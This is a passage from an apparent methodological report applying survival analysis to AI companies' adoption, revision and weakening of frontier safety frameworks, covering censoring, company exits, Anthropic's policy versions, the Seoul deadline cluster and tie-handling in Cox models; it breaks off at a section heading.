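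Counting a late entrant as at risk from the start of the study includes months in which it could not have adopted. Suppose a study lasts 24 months and begins with six companies, three of which adopt, in months 6, 12 and 18. Four more companies enter after month 12, and two of them adopt, in months 15 and 21. If the hazard is constant, its estimate is the number of adoptions divided by the company-months at risk.

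| Companies | Adoptions | Months at risk, late entry | Hazard | Months at risk, all from month 1 | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six original | 3 | 108 | 2.8% | 108 | 2.8% |
| Four late | 2 | 36 | 5.6% | 84 | 2.4% |
| All ten | 5 | 144 | 3.5% | 192 | 2.6% |

The late entrants adopt at twice the rate of the original companies, but the error makes them look slower and lowers the estimated overall hazard by a quarter.

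The 48 false zeros distort a study of imitation even more, because they all fall in the first year, when few other companies have adopted. With correct entry dates, the hazard is 3.0% in the first year and 3.8% in the second. The false zeros lower the first-year figure to 1.8% and leave the second unchanged, so the hazard appears to more than double. In a model with a variable for peer exposure, the number of companies that have already adopted, this increase could look like imitation.

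A company can write a policy while its first large model is still in training. If the coder uses the model's release as the entry date, a careful company may adopt before that date, and the analysis will exclude it. The start of frontier development would be a better entry date, but companies rarely announce it. A practical compromise is to use the company's first public statement that it is training such a model, and to repeat the analysis with the release date.

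### Companies that had already adopted

If observation starts with the Seoul signature, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already adopted. So has Magic, if it signed in February 2025. None of the four belongs in the risk set, and f(t)/S(e) does not apply to a company with t earlier than e. That leaves eight adoptions, all by companies that had already promised to publish a framework. This is a reasonable sample for studying the promise, but it provides little evidence about voluntary adoption without one.

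The four should still count towards peer exposure from the first month, because other companies could read their frameworks even if these were published before the study period began.

Sometimes a researcher knows only that a company had adopted by month e. The observation is left-censored if the company was already at risk of adopting and would have been in the dataset whether or not it had adopted. It then contributes 1 − S(e), the probability of adopting by month e, to the likelihood. The first framework came eight months before the Seoul summit, so at a monthly hazard of 5%, a company known only to have adopted by the summit would contribute 1 − 0.95^8, or 0.34. But the four companies' adoption dates are known at least to the month, so starting in September 2023 and using those dates is more informative.

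Starting the clock at Anthropic's adoption makes its waiting time zero by construction and guarantees an adoption in the first month. The estimate should therefore be run with and without Anthropic's event. In both versions, Anthropic still counts as an earlier adopter for the other companies.

### Inflection after March 2024

Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, still exists, but it lost most of its staff in 2024. On 19 March, Microsoft announced that it had hired people from Inflection, including Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three co-founders. The CMA understood that the hires amounted to almost the whole team. Microsoft also acquired a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) records that the regulator treated the arrangement as a merger and cleared it on 4 September.

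On the day of the announcement, Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) named Sean White chief executive and promised to focus on custom models for business customers. Two months later, Inflection signed the Seoul commitments. In a March 2025 interview with White, Tech Brew (2025) referred to his earlier statements that the company was no longer focused on building next-generation frontier models. Inflection AI's more recent page, *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence*, calls the company "one of the original frontier LLM creators" and describes work on fine-tuning and on smaller models derived from its own larger ones.

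A coder can follow either the legal entity or the activity. The CMA followed the activity. It treats an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business, and it concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. On this approach, Inflection has seven monthly rows, from September 2023 until it leaves the risk set in March 2024. If the coder follows the legal entity, Inflection has 27 rows, because it stays at risk through November 2025, the last month in which it is confirmed to have had no framework.

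If the population is signatories, the unit must be the legal entity, because Inflection made the promise as a company after its staff had left. In a study of frontier developers, the development activity is more relevant than the legal entity. In either case, Microsoft's later framework should not count as an adoption by Inflection, because Microsoft was already in the risk set as a separate company.

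### xAI becomes SpaceXAI

xAI's change of identity took place in stages. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, as Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported on the second of that month. In May, Musk said that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company, according to Bernama. The new name became official in July, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported.

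None of this affects xAI's first adoption if the event is its framework of August 2025, because xAI had left the risk set about six months before the sale. SpaceX's offering documents describe xAI as the foundation of its AI division, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026), so the frontier work continues under a new owner. xAI and SpaceXAI should therefore share one permanent identifier in the dataset, with dated names. Otherwise a coder might enter SpaceXAI as a new company without a framework and then record its reissue of the old framework as a first adoption.

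The sale would matter more under a coding rule that rejected the August document, because xAI would then still have been at risk in February 2026. In that case, its successor should take over xAI's place in the risk set and its history.

### Exits that prevent adoption

A company is an ordinary censored case if it could still adopt a framework when observation ended, for instance because the dataset closed. An exit is a competing event if the company can no longer adopt afterwards, as when it shuts down. Inflection's loss of its frontier team is a competing event if the study follows activities, but if the study follows legal entities, Inflection is an ordinary right-censored company. xAI's sale was not a competing event, because its frontier work continued.

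The rows used to estimate the monthly hazard among remaining companies are the same whether a company closes or the researcher loses track of it. If either happens in month 10, the company has no row for month 11. The distinction matters when estimating what share of companies will eventually adopt.

Suppose that each month 5% of the companies still at risk adopt a framework and another 2% stop frontier development. After 24 months, the proportion that has adopted is:

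(0.05 / 0.07) × (1 − 0.93^24) = 59%

Another 24% have left, and 17% are still at risk. Treating the exits as ordinary censoring and calculating 1 − 0.95^24 would give 71%, the share that would adopt if no company ever left and the hazard stayed the same. This is higher than the share that adopts when companies can leave. Adoption under a legal duty can also be a competing event for voluntary adoption, which the later section on deadlines and laws covers.

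### How far censoring could mislead

The researcher cannot test directly whether censoring is unrelated to adoption, because nobody observed whether the companies lost from the data later adopted a framework. The researcher can make extreme assumptions about those companies and check whether the results change.

How the researcher treats Inflection makes little difference to the 2025 hazard. Among the twenty signatories, the hazard is 7/15 (47%) if Inflection was still at risk and 7/14 (50%) if it had already left. It is 8/15 (53%) if the researcher assumes that an intact Inflection would have published a framework that year.

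Gaps in the trackers matter more. The trackers' evidence for 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute stops in December 2025, when twelve of the twenty signatories had adopted a framework. The share in June 2026 was therefore between 60% (if none of these six had adopted one since) and 90% (if all six had), with the lower end much more plausible.

These gaps are also unlikely to be random, because the AI Safety Index selects companies mainly by capability and may soon drop DeepSeek. A company that has fallen behind may have less reason to write a frontier safety framework, so if the index drops it, the remaining companies will tend to be more likely to adopt one. An analysis that treats such departures as random will overestimate how many companies eventually adopt. Researchers can avoid this bias by continuing to collect evidence about a company after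 a tracker drops it.

### "Not yet" and "never"

A right-censored company may publish next month or never, and its row of zeros looks the same in both cases. Berry and Berry's data on state lotteries, for example, ended in 1986 with 27 adopters, but Mallinson and Jansa count 44 by 2013. A researcher who had classed the remaining states as permanent refusers in 1986 would have been wrong about most of them.

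For AI companies, outside evidence can help to separate the cases:

- Mistral has promised a framework and still develops leading models, so "not yet" is a fair description.
- Inflection appears to have stopped frontier development and is no longer at risk in a study that follows activities, though it could re-enter if it trained another frontier model.
- Samsung may never have had a frontier model, in which case it was never at risk in such a study.

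The label "never" should apply only to a company that remains able to adopt a framework but never will. A dataset with a closing date cannot show this for an individual company, because the company could still adopt after that date. Some models instead estimate the proportion of companies that will never adopt, and a later section examines whether a dozen adoptions are enough data to support such models.

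### Policies that outsiders cannot see

Some companies without a published framework may have an internal one. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold some implementation details from the public, and ask them to share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Companies that signed still promised to publish a framework, but their public documents may understate their internal procedures. DeepSeek has reportedly run tests for dangerous capabilities that it has not disclosed. These could be part of an internal framework or isolated research. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

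The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice, because companies control what they disclose. It sends companies a questionnaire to fill some of the gaps. The answers would be most useful for companies without a published framework, but of the four such companies in its summer 2026 index, only Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

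The main rule defines adoption as publication, so a company with only an unpublished policy has not adopted and is correctly right-censored. Companies may still learn about each other's policies privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about risk and safety with each other. The six members that Zhang and colleagues name (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all published frameworks, and some may have known about the others' plans beforehand.

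If adoption means that a company has a policy at all, the publication date is only the latest possible adoption date. A company that has published nothing may have an unpublished policy, so it can no longer be treated as right-censored at C, the last month observed. Its likelihood contribution is S(C), the probability of not having adopted by month C, if it has no policy, and 1 − S(C) if it has an unpublished one. When the researcher cannot tell which, the contribution is the sum of the two, which is 1, so the company does not affect the estimate, however long it is observed.

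## Revised, weakened and withdrawn frameworks

If the clock starts in September 2023, Anthropic has exactly one row in a first-adoption model, because it adopts a framework that month and leaves the risk set. The data therefore omit the eight revisions it has made since, including one in February 2026 that removed the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Later changes to a framework do not matter in a study of why companies first publish, but a study of what happens to the commitments afterwards needs a date for every version, a rule for which changes count, and a model that allows more than one event per company.

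### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

METR lists the versions by month and gives no date for version 3.4. The exact dates below come from the change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The last column counts calendar months, as a researcher with only monthly dates would.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Months since previous version |
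|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | 13 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | 5 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | 2 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | 1 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | 2 |

These are effective dates. Anthropic promises to publish each version on or before the day it takes effect, so a version may have been public slightly earlier.

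Monthly dating makes versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Anthropic's framework simultaneous, because both fall in April 2026. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 each came 27 days after the previous version, but the first gap becomes zero months and the second becomes one. A table with one row per company per month can hold only one event for Anthropic in April 2026, so one of the eight revisions is lost. Software that works with start and end times usually rejects an interval of zero length.

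The usual remedies for ties do not help when one unit has two events at the same time. Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn (2002), in *Duration Models for Repeated Events*, say that better computing methods have all but removed the problem of ties in the Cox model, a regression for event times that leaves the shape of the baseline hazard open. But those methods deal with ties between different units. Knowing the month is precise enough for first adoptions, but revisions need to be dated to the day.

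### Editorial changes, substantive changes and replacements

Version numbers are not a safe guide to how much a company has changed, because each company numbers its own documents. A coder can compare the two texts instead:

1. Write out each commitment in the old text as a condition, a response and a check: what would have to happen, what the company would then do, and who would verify it.
2. Look for each commitment in the new text, and list any new ones.
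3. Code the revision as editorial if every condition, response and check is the same, and as substantive if at least one has changed, appeared or gone.
4. Code it as a replacement if the company has removed or rebuilt the central rule, the one that ties a finding of severe risk to limits on development or deployment.
5. Record the direction of each change separately, without adding them up.

Here is the result for Anthropic's eight revisions, based on its change log and, for version 3.0, on the texts.

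| Version | Stronger | Weaker | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Reaching the old threshold for self-replicating AI no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Substantive |
| 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Substantive |
| 2.2 | – | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Substantive |
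| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap | No unilateral pledge to hold back without adequate safeguards | Replacement |
| 3.1 | States that Anthropic may pause in other cases too | – | Borderline |
| 3.2 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review of risk reports | – | Substantive |
| 3.3 | Unclear: new wording for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | Substantive |
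| 3.4 | Must disclose that it has redacted a report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff | Substantive |

No version is purely editorial, because Anthropic bundles its typo corrections with other changes. Version 3.1 comes closest. Anthropic calls its changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledges that some changes to the threshold for automated research are substantive. That threshold determines when Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply, so version 3.1 counts as a substantive revision under the rule. If a coder relied on Anthropic's overall description and classified it as editorial, the gap between version 3.2 and the previous substantive revision would be 64 days instead of 27.

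The major version number is not enough to distinguish a revision from a replacement. In version 2.0, Anthropic reorganised much of the policy but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so that version is a substantive revision, while version 3.0 is a replacement.

### What changed in version 3.0

In its change log, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement for details. It does not mention the pledge in the log, although it gives a paragraph to the insiders it excluded in version 2.2. A coder who used only change logs would miss the change to the pledge, which is the most important in the policy's history.

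In the summary of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. In the current version, Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

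Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers, and if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that automated research probably caused.

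- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases but does not promise to. The earlier pledge did not normally depend on competitors, although under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The earlier pledge also applied to less advanced capabilities, such as significantly helping people with basic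 scientific training make biological weapons.

The central rule has therefore changed, so version 3.0 is a replacement, even if Anthropic had good reasons for the change. But version 3.0 also added duties to publish a risk report every three to six months and to obtain an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. A single score for "stronger" or "weaker" would hide either the lost pledge or the new duties.

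### Four companies and their pause commitments

The Future of Life Institute reports in its summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach their own red lines. The evidence is thinner than this headline claim suggests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* presents the finding as the reviewers' collective view, but the institute's detailed discussion mostly attributes the criticisms to "one reviewer" out of seven. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Anthropic's own policy confirms the finding for that company.

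The stated reasons concern competitors. Anthropic cites the collective action problem, and a reviewer says OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. The institute's discussion of safety frameworks gives no separate reason for Google DeepMind or Meta. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped together on verifiable terms. The reviewers object that if every company waits for the others, the result is a collective race to the bottom.

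One revision by each of the other three companies shows how far the coding rule can go.

**OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025).** This is a revision if the beta counts as OpenAI's first framework. The beta tracked four risks, including persuasion, but METR lists only three for version 2: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI still promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" threshold. This substantive revision keeps the central rule but narrows the framework's scope and, if the reviewer is right about competitors, weakens the commitment.

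**Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025).** The institute reports that Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and METR finds both in version 3.0. This is a substantive revision that widens the framework's scope. One reviewer says Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, but METR credited version 3.0 with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Either the change came in the update of 17 April 2026, or METR and the reviewer interpret the same text differently.

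**Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026).** In its original framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. METR listed only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons among the risks that framework covered. The institute now credits Meta with provisions on loss of control but says the company has backslid on pausing. Regardless of its new title, the new framework is a replacement if it has no rule for stopping and a substantive revision if it keeps a weaker one.

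The codes for the two April 2026 texts are provisional until someone compares their wording with the earlier versions, because a reviewer's remark shows the direction of a change but not its size.

If both companies did weaken their pledges that month, three of the four retreats came within 52 days, from 24 February to 17 April. This clustering could reflect imitation, the same competitive pressure on all three companies, or revisions prompted by law. These pledges are also linked in a way that first adoptions are not, since a company that makes its promise depend on what its competitors do has written peer influence into the pledge.

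The institute's grades would hide the retreat. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, the safety-framework grade rose for all four companies.

### Does a weakened framework still count?

The answer depends on the definition. For Anthropic, the results after version 3.0 are as follows.

| Definition | Still an adopter? |
|---|---|
| The company claims to have a framework | Yes |
| Main rule: the company commits to some response to a severe risk | Yes, it has planned protections for each threshold |
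| The policy has capability thresholds | Yes |
| Strict Seoul reading, with both halting conditions | Only if a promise that depends on competitors is enough |
| All nine of METR's elements | Only if a promise that depends on competitors is enough |

Under the two strictest definitions, six companies qualified in December 2025. If a conditional pledge is not enough and the institute is right about all four companies, only G42 and Microsoft still qualify. OpenAI would also qualify if METR's reading of version 2 is correct. All six would still qualify under the main rule.

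A company that later fails the test still adopted a framework, so the researcher should keep its original adoption date in the dataset and add the date it stopped qualifying. The company is at risk of adopting again from that second date. A study of first adoptions can ignore the second date.

Peer exposure is harder to define. It could be the number of companies that have ever adopted a framework, which can only rise, or the number that currently qualify, which under the nine-element rule could have dropped from six to two within months. The current count is better if companies copy what their competitors do now, and the cumulative count is better if companies keep using early policies as templates. The researcher should choose between them before looking at the results.

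A company withdraws a framework when it says the policy no longer applies, or when it removes the text without publishing a successor. A dead link alone is weak evidence of withdrawal, because companies reorganise their websites. If the company makes no announcement, the withdrawal date is interval-censored between the last archived capture that shows the framework and the first capture without it. None of the five adopters in the summer 2026 index has withdrawn its framework in this sense.

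### Repeated events

A repeated-event model keeps a company in the data after it adopts a framework. The researcher has to decide when the company becomes at risk of its next event, from what point to measure time, and whether all events share a baseline hazard.

Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn compare three families of models. The Andersen-Gill (AG) model treats a company's events as independent unless the researcher adds variables for its history, and gives them all the same baseline. The Wei, Lin and Weissfeld (WLW) model has a separate baseline for each event but treats every company as at risk of all its events from the beginning. This suits tumours, which can develop at the same time, but not framework revisions, because a company cannot revise a framework it has not published. In the Prentice, Williams and Peterson (PWP) model, a company becomes at risk of its second event only after the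 first. If events happen on days 100 and 185, the PWP model treats the company as at risk of the second from day 101 to day 185, whereas the WLW model would treat it as at risk from day 0.

The PWP model is the natural one for revisions. It comes in two versions, which differ in the clock:

- from the start: h(k, t) = h₀(k, t) × exp(βx)
- from the last event: h(k, t) = h₀(k, t − t(k−1)) × exp(βx)

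Here k is the number of the event, t is the time since the start, t(k−1) is the time of the previous event, x is a characteristic of the company and β is its effect. The baseline h₀ has its own shape for each k. For Anthropic's version 2.2, t is 603 days, counted from version 1.0, and t − t(k−1) is 44 days, counted from the previous revision.

Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn expect the restarting clock to suit most political data, except when members of Congress change their position on an issue, because the chance of each switch builds up from their first vote. A restarting clock makes sense for frameworks if companies revise a text because it has aged. Summits and new laws affect every company on the same date, so they belong in the model as variables that change over time.

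These choices can change the results. Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn reanalysed data on military disputes between 827 pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985. In the AG model, a one-point rise in a pair's democracy score lowered the hazard of a dispute by 36%. In both PWP models, the estimated effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Economic growth had an effect in all the repeated-event models, but no such effect appeared in a model of first disputes alone.

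Separate baselines need enough companies at each step. At most twelve companies have been at risk of a first revision, and Anthropic appears to be the only one that has made more than a handful of revisions. A separate baseline for the seventh revision would describe Anthropic alone. Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn suggest combining the later events, which here would mean one baseline for first adoption and another for all later revisions. They also cluster the standard errors by unit.

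Some companies may revise their frameworks more often than others for reasons nobody has measured. A frailty model accounts for this by adding a random term for each company. In the simulations in *Analyzing the Robustness of Semi-Parametric Duration Models* (2017), a frailty model that also accounts for the order of events performed best. But with so few companies, it would be hard to distinguish a company's general tendency to revise from the effect of its earlier revisions.

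### Moves between states

Repeated-event models treat all revisions as the same kind of event. In a multi-state model, which Metzger and Jones (2016), in *Surviving Phases*, introduced to political scientists, a company occupies one state at a time and each type of move has its own hazard. For frameworks, the states could be none, draft, framework, strengthened, weakened and withdrawn. With monthly data, the hazard of moving from state g to state h is:

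a(g, h, t) = P(state h in month t + 1 | state g in month t)

For each period, the researcher estimates the probability that a company in state g moves to another state. The method is the same as for the hazard of first adoption, with the companies in state g as the risk set. Multiplying the matrices of these probabilities, period by period, gives the probability that a company is in any given state later.

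Suppose ten companies have no framework. In the first quarter, two publish one. In the second, two of the remaining eight publish, and one of the first two weakens its framework. A company that starts with none has these probabilities of being in each state after two quarters:

- none: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6
- framework: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3
- weakened: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

A first-adoption model would record only that 40% had adopted a framework. The multi-state model also records that a quarter of those adopters have since weakened theirs.

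Pooling the moves could hide different effects behind one coefficient, a risk Boehmke describes for policy components. In a simulation, Metzger and Jones gave one variable an effect of 0.5 on one exit from a state and 3.0 on another. When they used a single coefficient for both exits, the estimate was about 1.26.

The model needs far more data than currently exist. Metzger and Jones tabulate one application, on the survival of democracies, with four types of transition and 123 observed transitions. The rarest type occurred 15 times. A model of frameworks with six states would have about eleven plausible types of transition. Of METR's twelve companies, eleven went directly from having no framework to having one, and xAI had a draft first. At most four companies are known to have weakened their pause commitments. Most of the other hazards would have to be estimated from a few cases or none.

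"Strengthened" and "weakened" are also awkward as states, since a single revision, such as Anthropic's version 2.0, can do both. Tracking one commitment is cleaner. For the pledge to hold back without adequate safeguards, the states could be none, limited (a promise only for certain competitive situations) and general. Anthropic was in the general state for 889 days, from version 1.0 to version 3.0, and has been in the limited state since. The other seven revisions don't change the state.

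In its basic form, the model also assumes that a company's next move depends only on its current state. Under this assumption, a company that weakened its pledge after two years has the same prospects as one that did so after two months. Restarting the clock on entry to each state relaxes the assumption, as does adding a variable for the time spent in the previous state, but either change requires estimating more from the same few events.

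| Model | Data needed |
|---|---|
| First adoption | One date or interval per company |
| AG | The date of every revision that counts |
| PWP, clock from the start | The same, in order, with several companies at each step |
| PWP, clock from the last revision | The same, dated to the day |
| Multi-state | Every version, coded for state, and several examples of each move |

For now, the version histories are best suited to description. A researcher could fit a PWP model with two baselines once someone has dated all twelve companies' revisions.

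### Why the number of revisions does not measure commitment

Anthropic made its first four revisions in 889 days, about one every 222 days, and its next four in 134 days, about one every 34 days. This more than sixfold increase in the rate of revision came immediately after Anthropic dropped its central pledge, so frequent revision does not show commitment.

Some revisions require little new behaviour. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework requires it to disclose when it has redacted a risk report, which Anthropic says its previous report already did. A company can also publish five changes in one version, as Anthropic did in 3.4, or spread them over five. Policies with precise thresholds need correction more often than vague ones, because the thresholds become outdated as models improve. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since version 3.0 and says the threshold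 has been hard to define.

Companies also differ in how visibly they revise their frameworks. Anthropic promises to record the changes in each new version, so outsiders can count its revisions. Nvidia probably replaced its file without an announcement, so a count would show zero revisions. Dividing the count by the months since adoption corrects for the extra time early adopters have had to revise, but not for the other problems. How long a company kept a particular commitment is a better measure, because it does not depend on how the company numbers or announces its versions.

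## Shared deadlines and legal duties to publish

Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon seem to have published their first frameworks within about nine days in February 2025, and xAI released its draft in the same period. Meta was probably first. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), dated 6 February, says Meta had released its framework that week. xAI's draft is dated 10 February and Cohere's announcement 11 February. METR appears to list frameworks in order of publication, and it puts G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon between Meta and xAI. Cohere's position means the order can't be exact, unless its file went online before the announcement.

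The Paris summit opened on 10 February, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives as the deadline for the promise made in Seoul. All of these companies had signed it. The Center for AI Policy wrote that Meta had not acted entirely at its own discretion, because it had already committed to it.

### How a deadline can look like imitation

With daily data, peer exposure (the number of earlier adopters) would have been five when Meta published and about nine when Cohere did. A company was far more likely to publish on one of those days than on an ordinary day in 2024, so a regression would associate more earlier adopters with a higher hazard, as if each framework had prompted the next.

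The same pattern appears when companies ignore each other. Suppose ten companies have promised to publish by the same day, and each one's hazard of publishing depends only on how close that day is.

| Day | Hazard | Expected number of earlier adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Three days before the deadline | 5% | 0 |
| Two days before | 10% | 0.5 |
| One day before | 20% | 1.5 |
| Deadline | 40% | 3.2 |
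| Day after | 1% | 5.9 |

The hazard of adoption and the number of earlier adopters rise together until the deadline, although neither affects the other. The day after the deadline, the hazard drops sharply even though the number of earlier adopters is at its highest. If companies were copying each other, the hazard should have stayed high for longer.

The real data resemble this invented example. In the next table, all twenty Seoul signatories count as at risk from September 2023, and adoption is dated to August 2025 for xAI and to March for Nvidia. The first row is approximate because it depends on the months in which Magic and Naver published.

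| Period | Adopters at the start of each month | Company-months at risk | Adoptions | Monthly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to January 2025 | 0–5 | 260–300 | 5 | Under 2% |
| February 2025 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| March to November 2025 | 10–12 | 79 | 2 | 2.5% |

The number of adopters doubled in February, and the hazard then fell almost to its earlier level. This pattern fits a deadline much better than imitation, but it does not rule imitation out. The companies most open to influence may all have published by the end of February, leaving only those that would never have followed anyone. A company might also have ignored the deadline if it had expected the others to do so.

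Companies are unlikely to have copied each other directly within those nine days, since a framework takes longer than that to write and approve. They could have coordinated earlier, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. But Cohere and G42, which are not members, published at the same time.

### Did companies sign in Seoul because others did?

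The shared deadline could itself be a product of peer influence, if companies signed in Seoul because they saw that their competitors would. This is plausible, since a company that stayed off a list containing OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would have had to explain its absence.

The dates can't test whether earlier signatories influenced later ones. The British and South Korean governments announced all sixteen signatories at once, as AGORA records, so the public record shows no earlier signatories for any of them. The four companies that joined later could see those sixteen names, but all four also appeared on the government's page on a single day. Only one of the four, Nvidia, is known to have published its first framework afterwards.

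The governments' invitation list, the dates on which companies privately agreed, and the names of any companies that refused would be better evidence. Interviews could establish whether officials told one company that another had already accepted.

Even if the reply is right, it places the influence in May 2024 or earlier. The event to explain would then be signing, and the order in which companies published the following February would not be evidence about why they signed. Controlling for signing would also remove any influence that worked through signing, so a small coefficient on peer exposure would not show that peers were unimportant.

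### Four adoptions in one month

Monthly data record the February frameworks as tied, which is a problem for the Cox model because it depends on the order of events. Each company has a risk score, exp(βx), where x is a characteristic of the company. When a company adopts a framework, the model compares its score with the total for all companies still at risk of adopting. The model then drops that company from the total before the next adoption, but when adoptions are tied, we don't know which company to drop first.

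Suppose ten companies are at risk, five large and five small, and four adopt in the same month, three large and one small. Let θ be the hazard of a large company relative to a small one. Each large company then has a risk score of θ, and each small company has a score of 1. The scores sum to R = 5θ + 5 for all ten companies and D = 3θ + 1 for the four adopters.

- The Breslow method uses the full R four times, so the likelihood is θ³ / R⁴.
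- The Efron method removes a quarter of the adopters' total score at each step, which gives θ³ / [R × (R − D/4) × (R − D/2) × (R − 3D/4)].
- The exact method calculates the probability of each of the 24 possible orders and adds them up.

A discrete-time model with a complementary log-log link avoids the question of order by giving each company its own probability of adopting during the month:

h(i,t) = 1 − exp(−exp(α(t) + βx(i)))

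This formula follows from a continuous-time proportional hazards model when the researcher sees only the month of adoption, so its exp(β) is the same hazard ratio, θ, that the Cox model estimates. In the example, 3/5 of the large companies and 1/5 of the small ones adopt, so θ is ln(0.4)/ln(0.8).

| Method | Estimated θ |
|---|---|
| Breslow | 3.00 |
| Efron | 3.69 |
| Exact | 3.85 |
| Complementary log-log | 4.11 |

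Breslow's estimate is the lowest because the method keeps companies in R after they have adopted. The other three are fairly close. An ordinary logit would give 6.0, but that is an odds ratio, which approximates the hazard ratio only when adoption is rare. Some software also uses "exact" for a method that treats the month as a single moment. That method also estimates an odds ratio, 4.9 in this example.

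These choices hardly matter in months when one company out of fifteen adopts a framework, but they matter in February 2025, when a third of the companies at risk adopted one. *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors* (2004) criticises diffusion researchers for neglecting this kind of choice and uses Berry and Berry's lottery data to demonstrate alternatives. The complementary log-log link is the natural option for the monthly table. No method for handling ties can recover the order in which companies adopted the February frameworks.

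### The deadline as a variable

The simplest way to put the deadline into the model is a variable, D(i,t), that is 1 for a company in February 2025 if it has promised to publish by then and 0 in every other row:

ln(−ln(1 − h(i,t))) = α + βx(i,t) + γD(i,t)

With no other predictors, the data on the twenty signatories give a hazard about twenty times higher in February 2025 than in the other months. If companies start publishing well ahead of a deadline, the variable could instead count the months left. A second variable could mark companies that have missed the deadline. This would be useful for xAI and perhaps Nvidia, although the hazard of 2.5% after February suggests that being overdue put little pressure on companies.

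If the study covers only signatories, the deadline variable is the same as an indicator for February 2025. It absorbs everything that happened to these companies that month, including any influence from peers. The model then estimates the effect of the count of all earlier adopters from the other months, where the hazard is about 2% whether the count is three or eleven. The apparent imitation disappears partly because the model attributes the whole cluster to the deadline by construction.

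Companies that had the same peers but no deadline would help separate the deadline's effect from peer influence. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, and neither published. But two companies are far too few for this comparison. Even if each had faced the signatories' hazard of 33%, the chance that neither would publish that month was (2/3)², or 44%.

A Cox model with a common calendar clock can't estimate the effect of such a deadline. Every company at risk has the same value of D on a given date, so exp(γD) is a factor of both the adopter's score and the total, R, and cancels out. A count of all earlier adopters cancels in the same way. The model can use peer exposure only if it differs between companies, for example if it counts the competitors in a company's own country that have already adopted.

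### Months when nobody or everybody adopts

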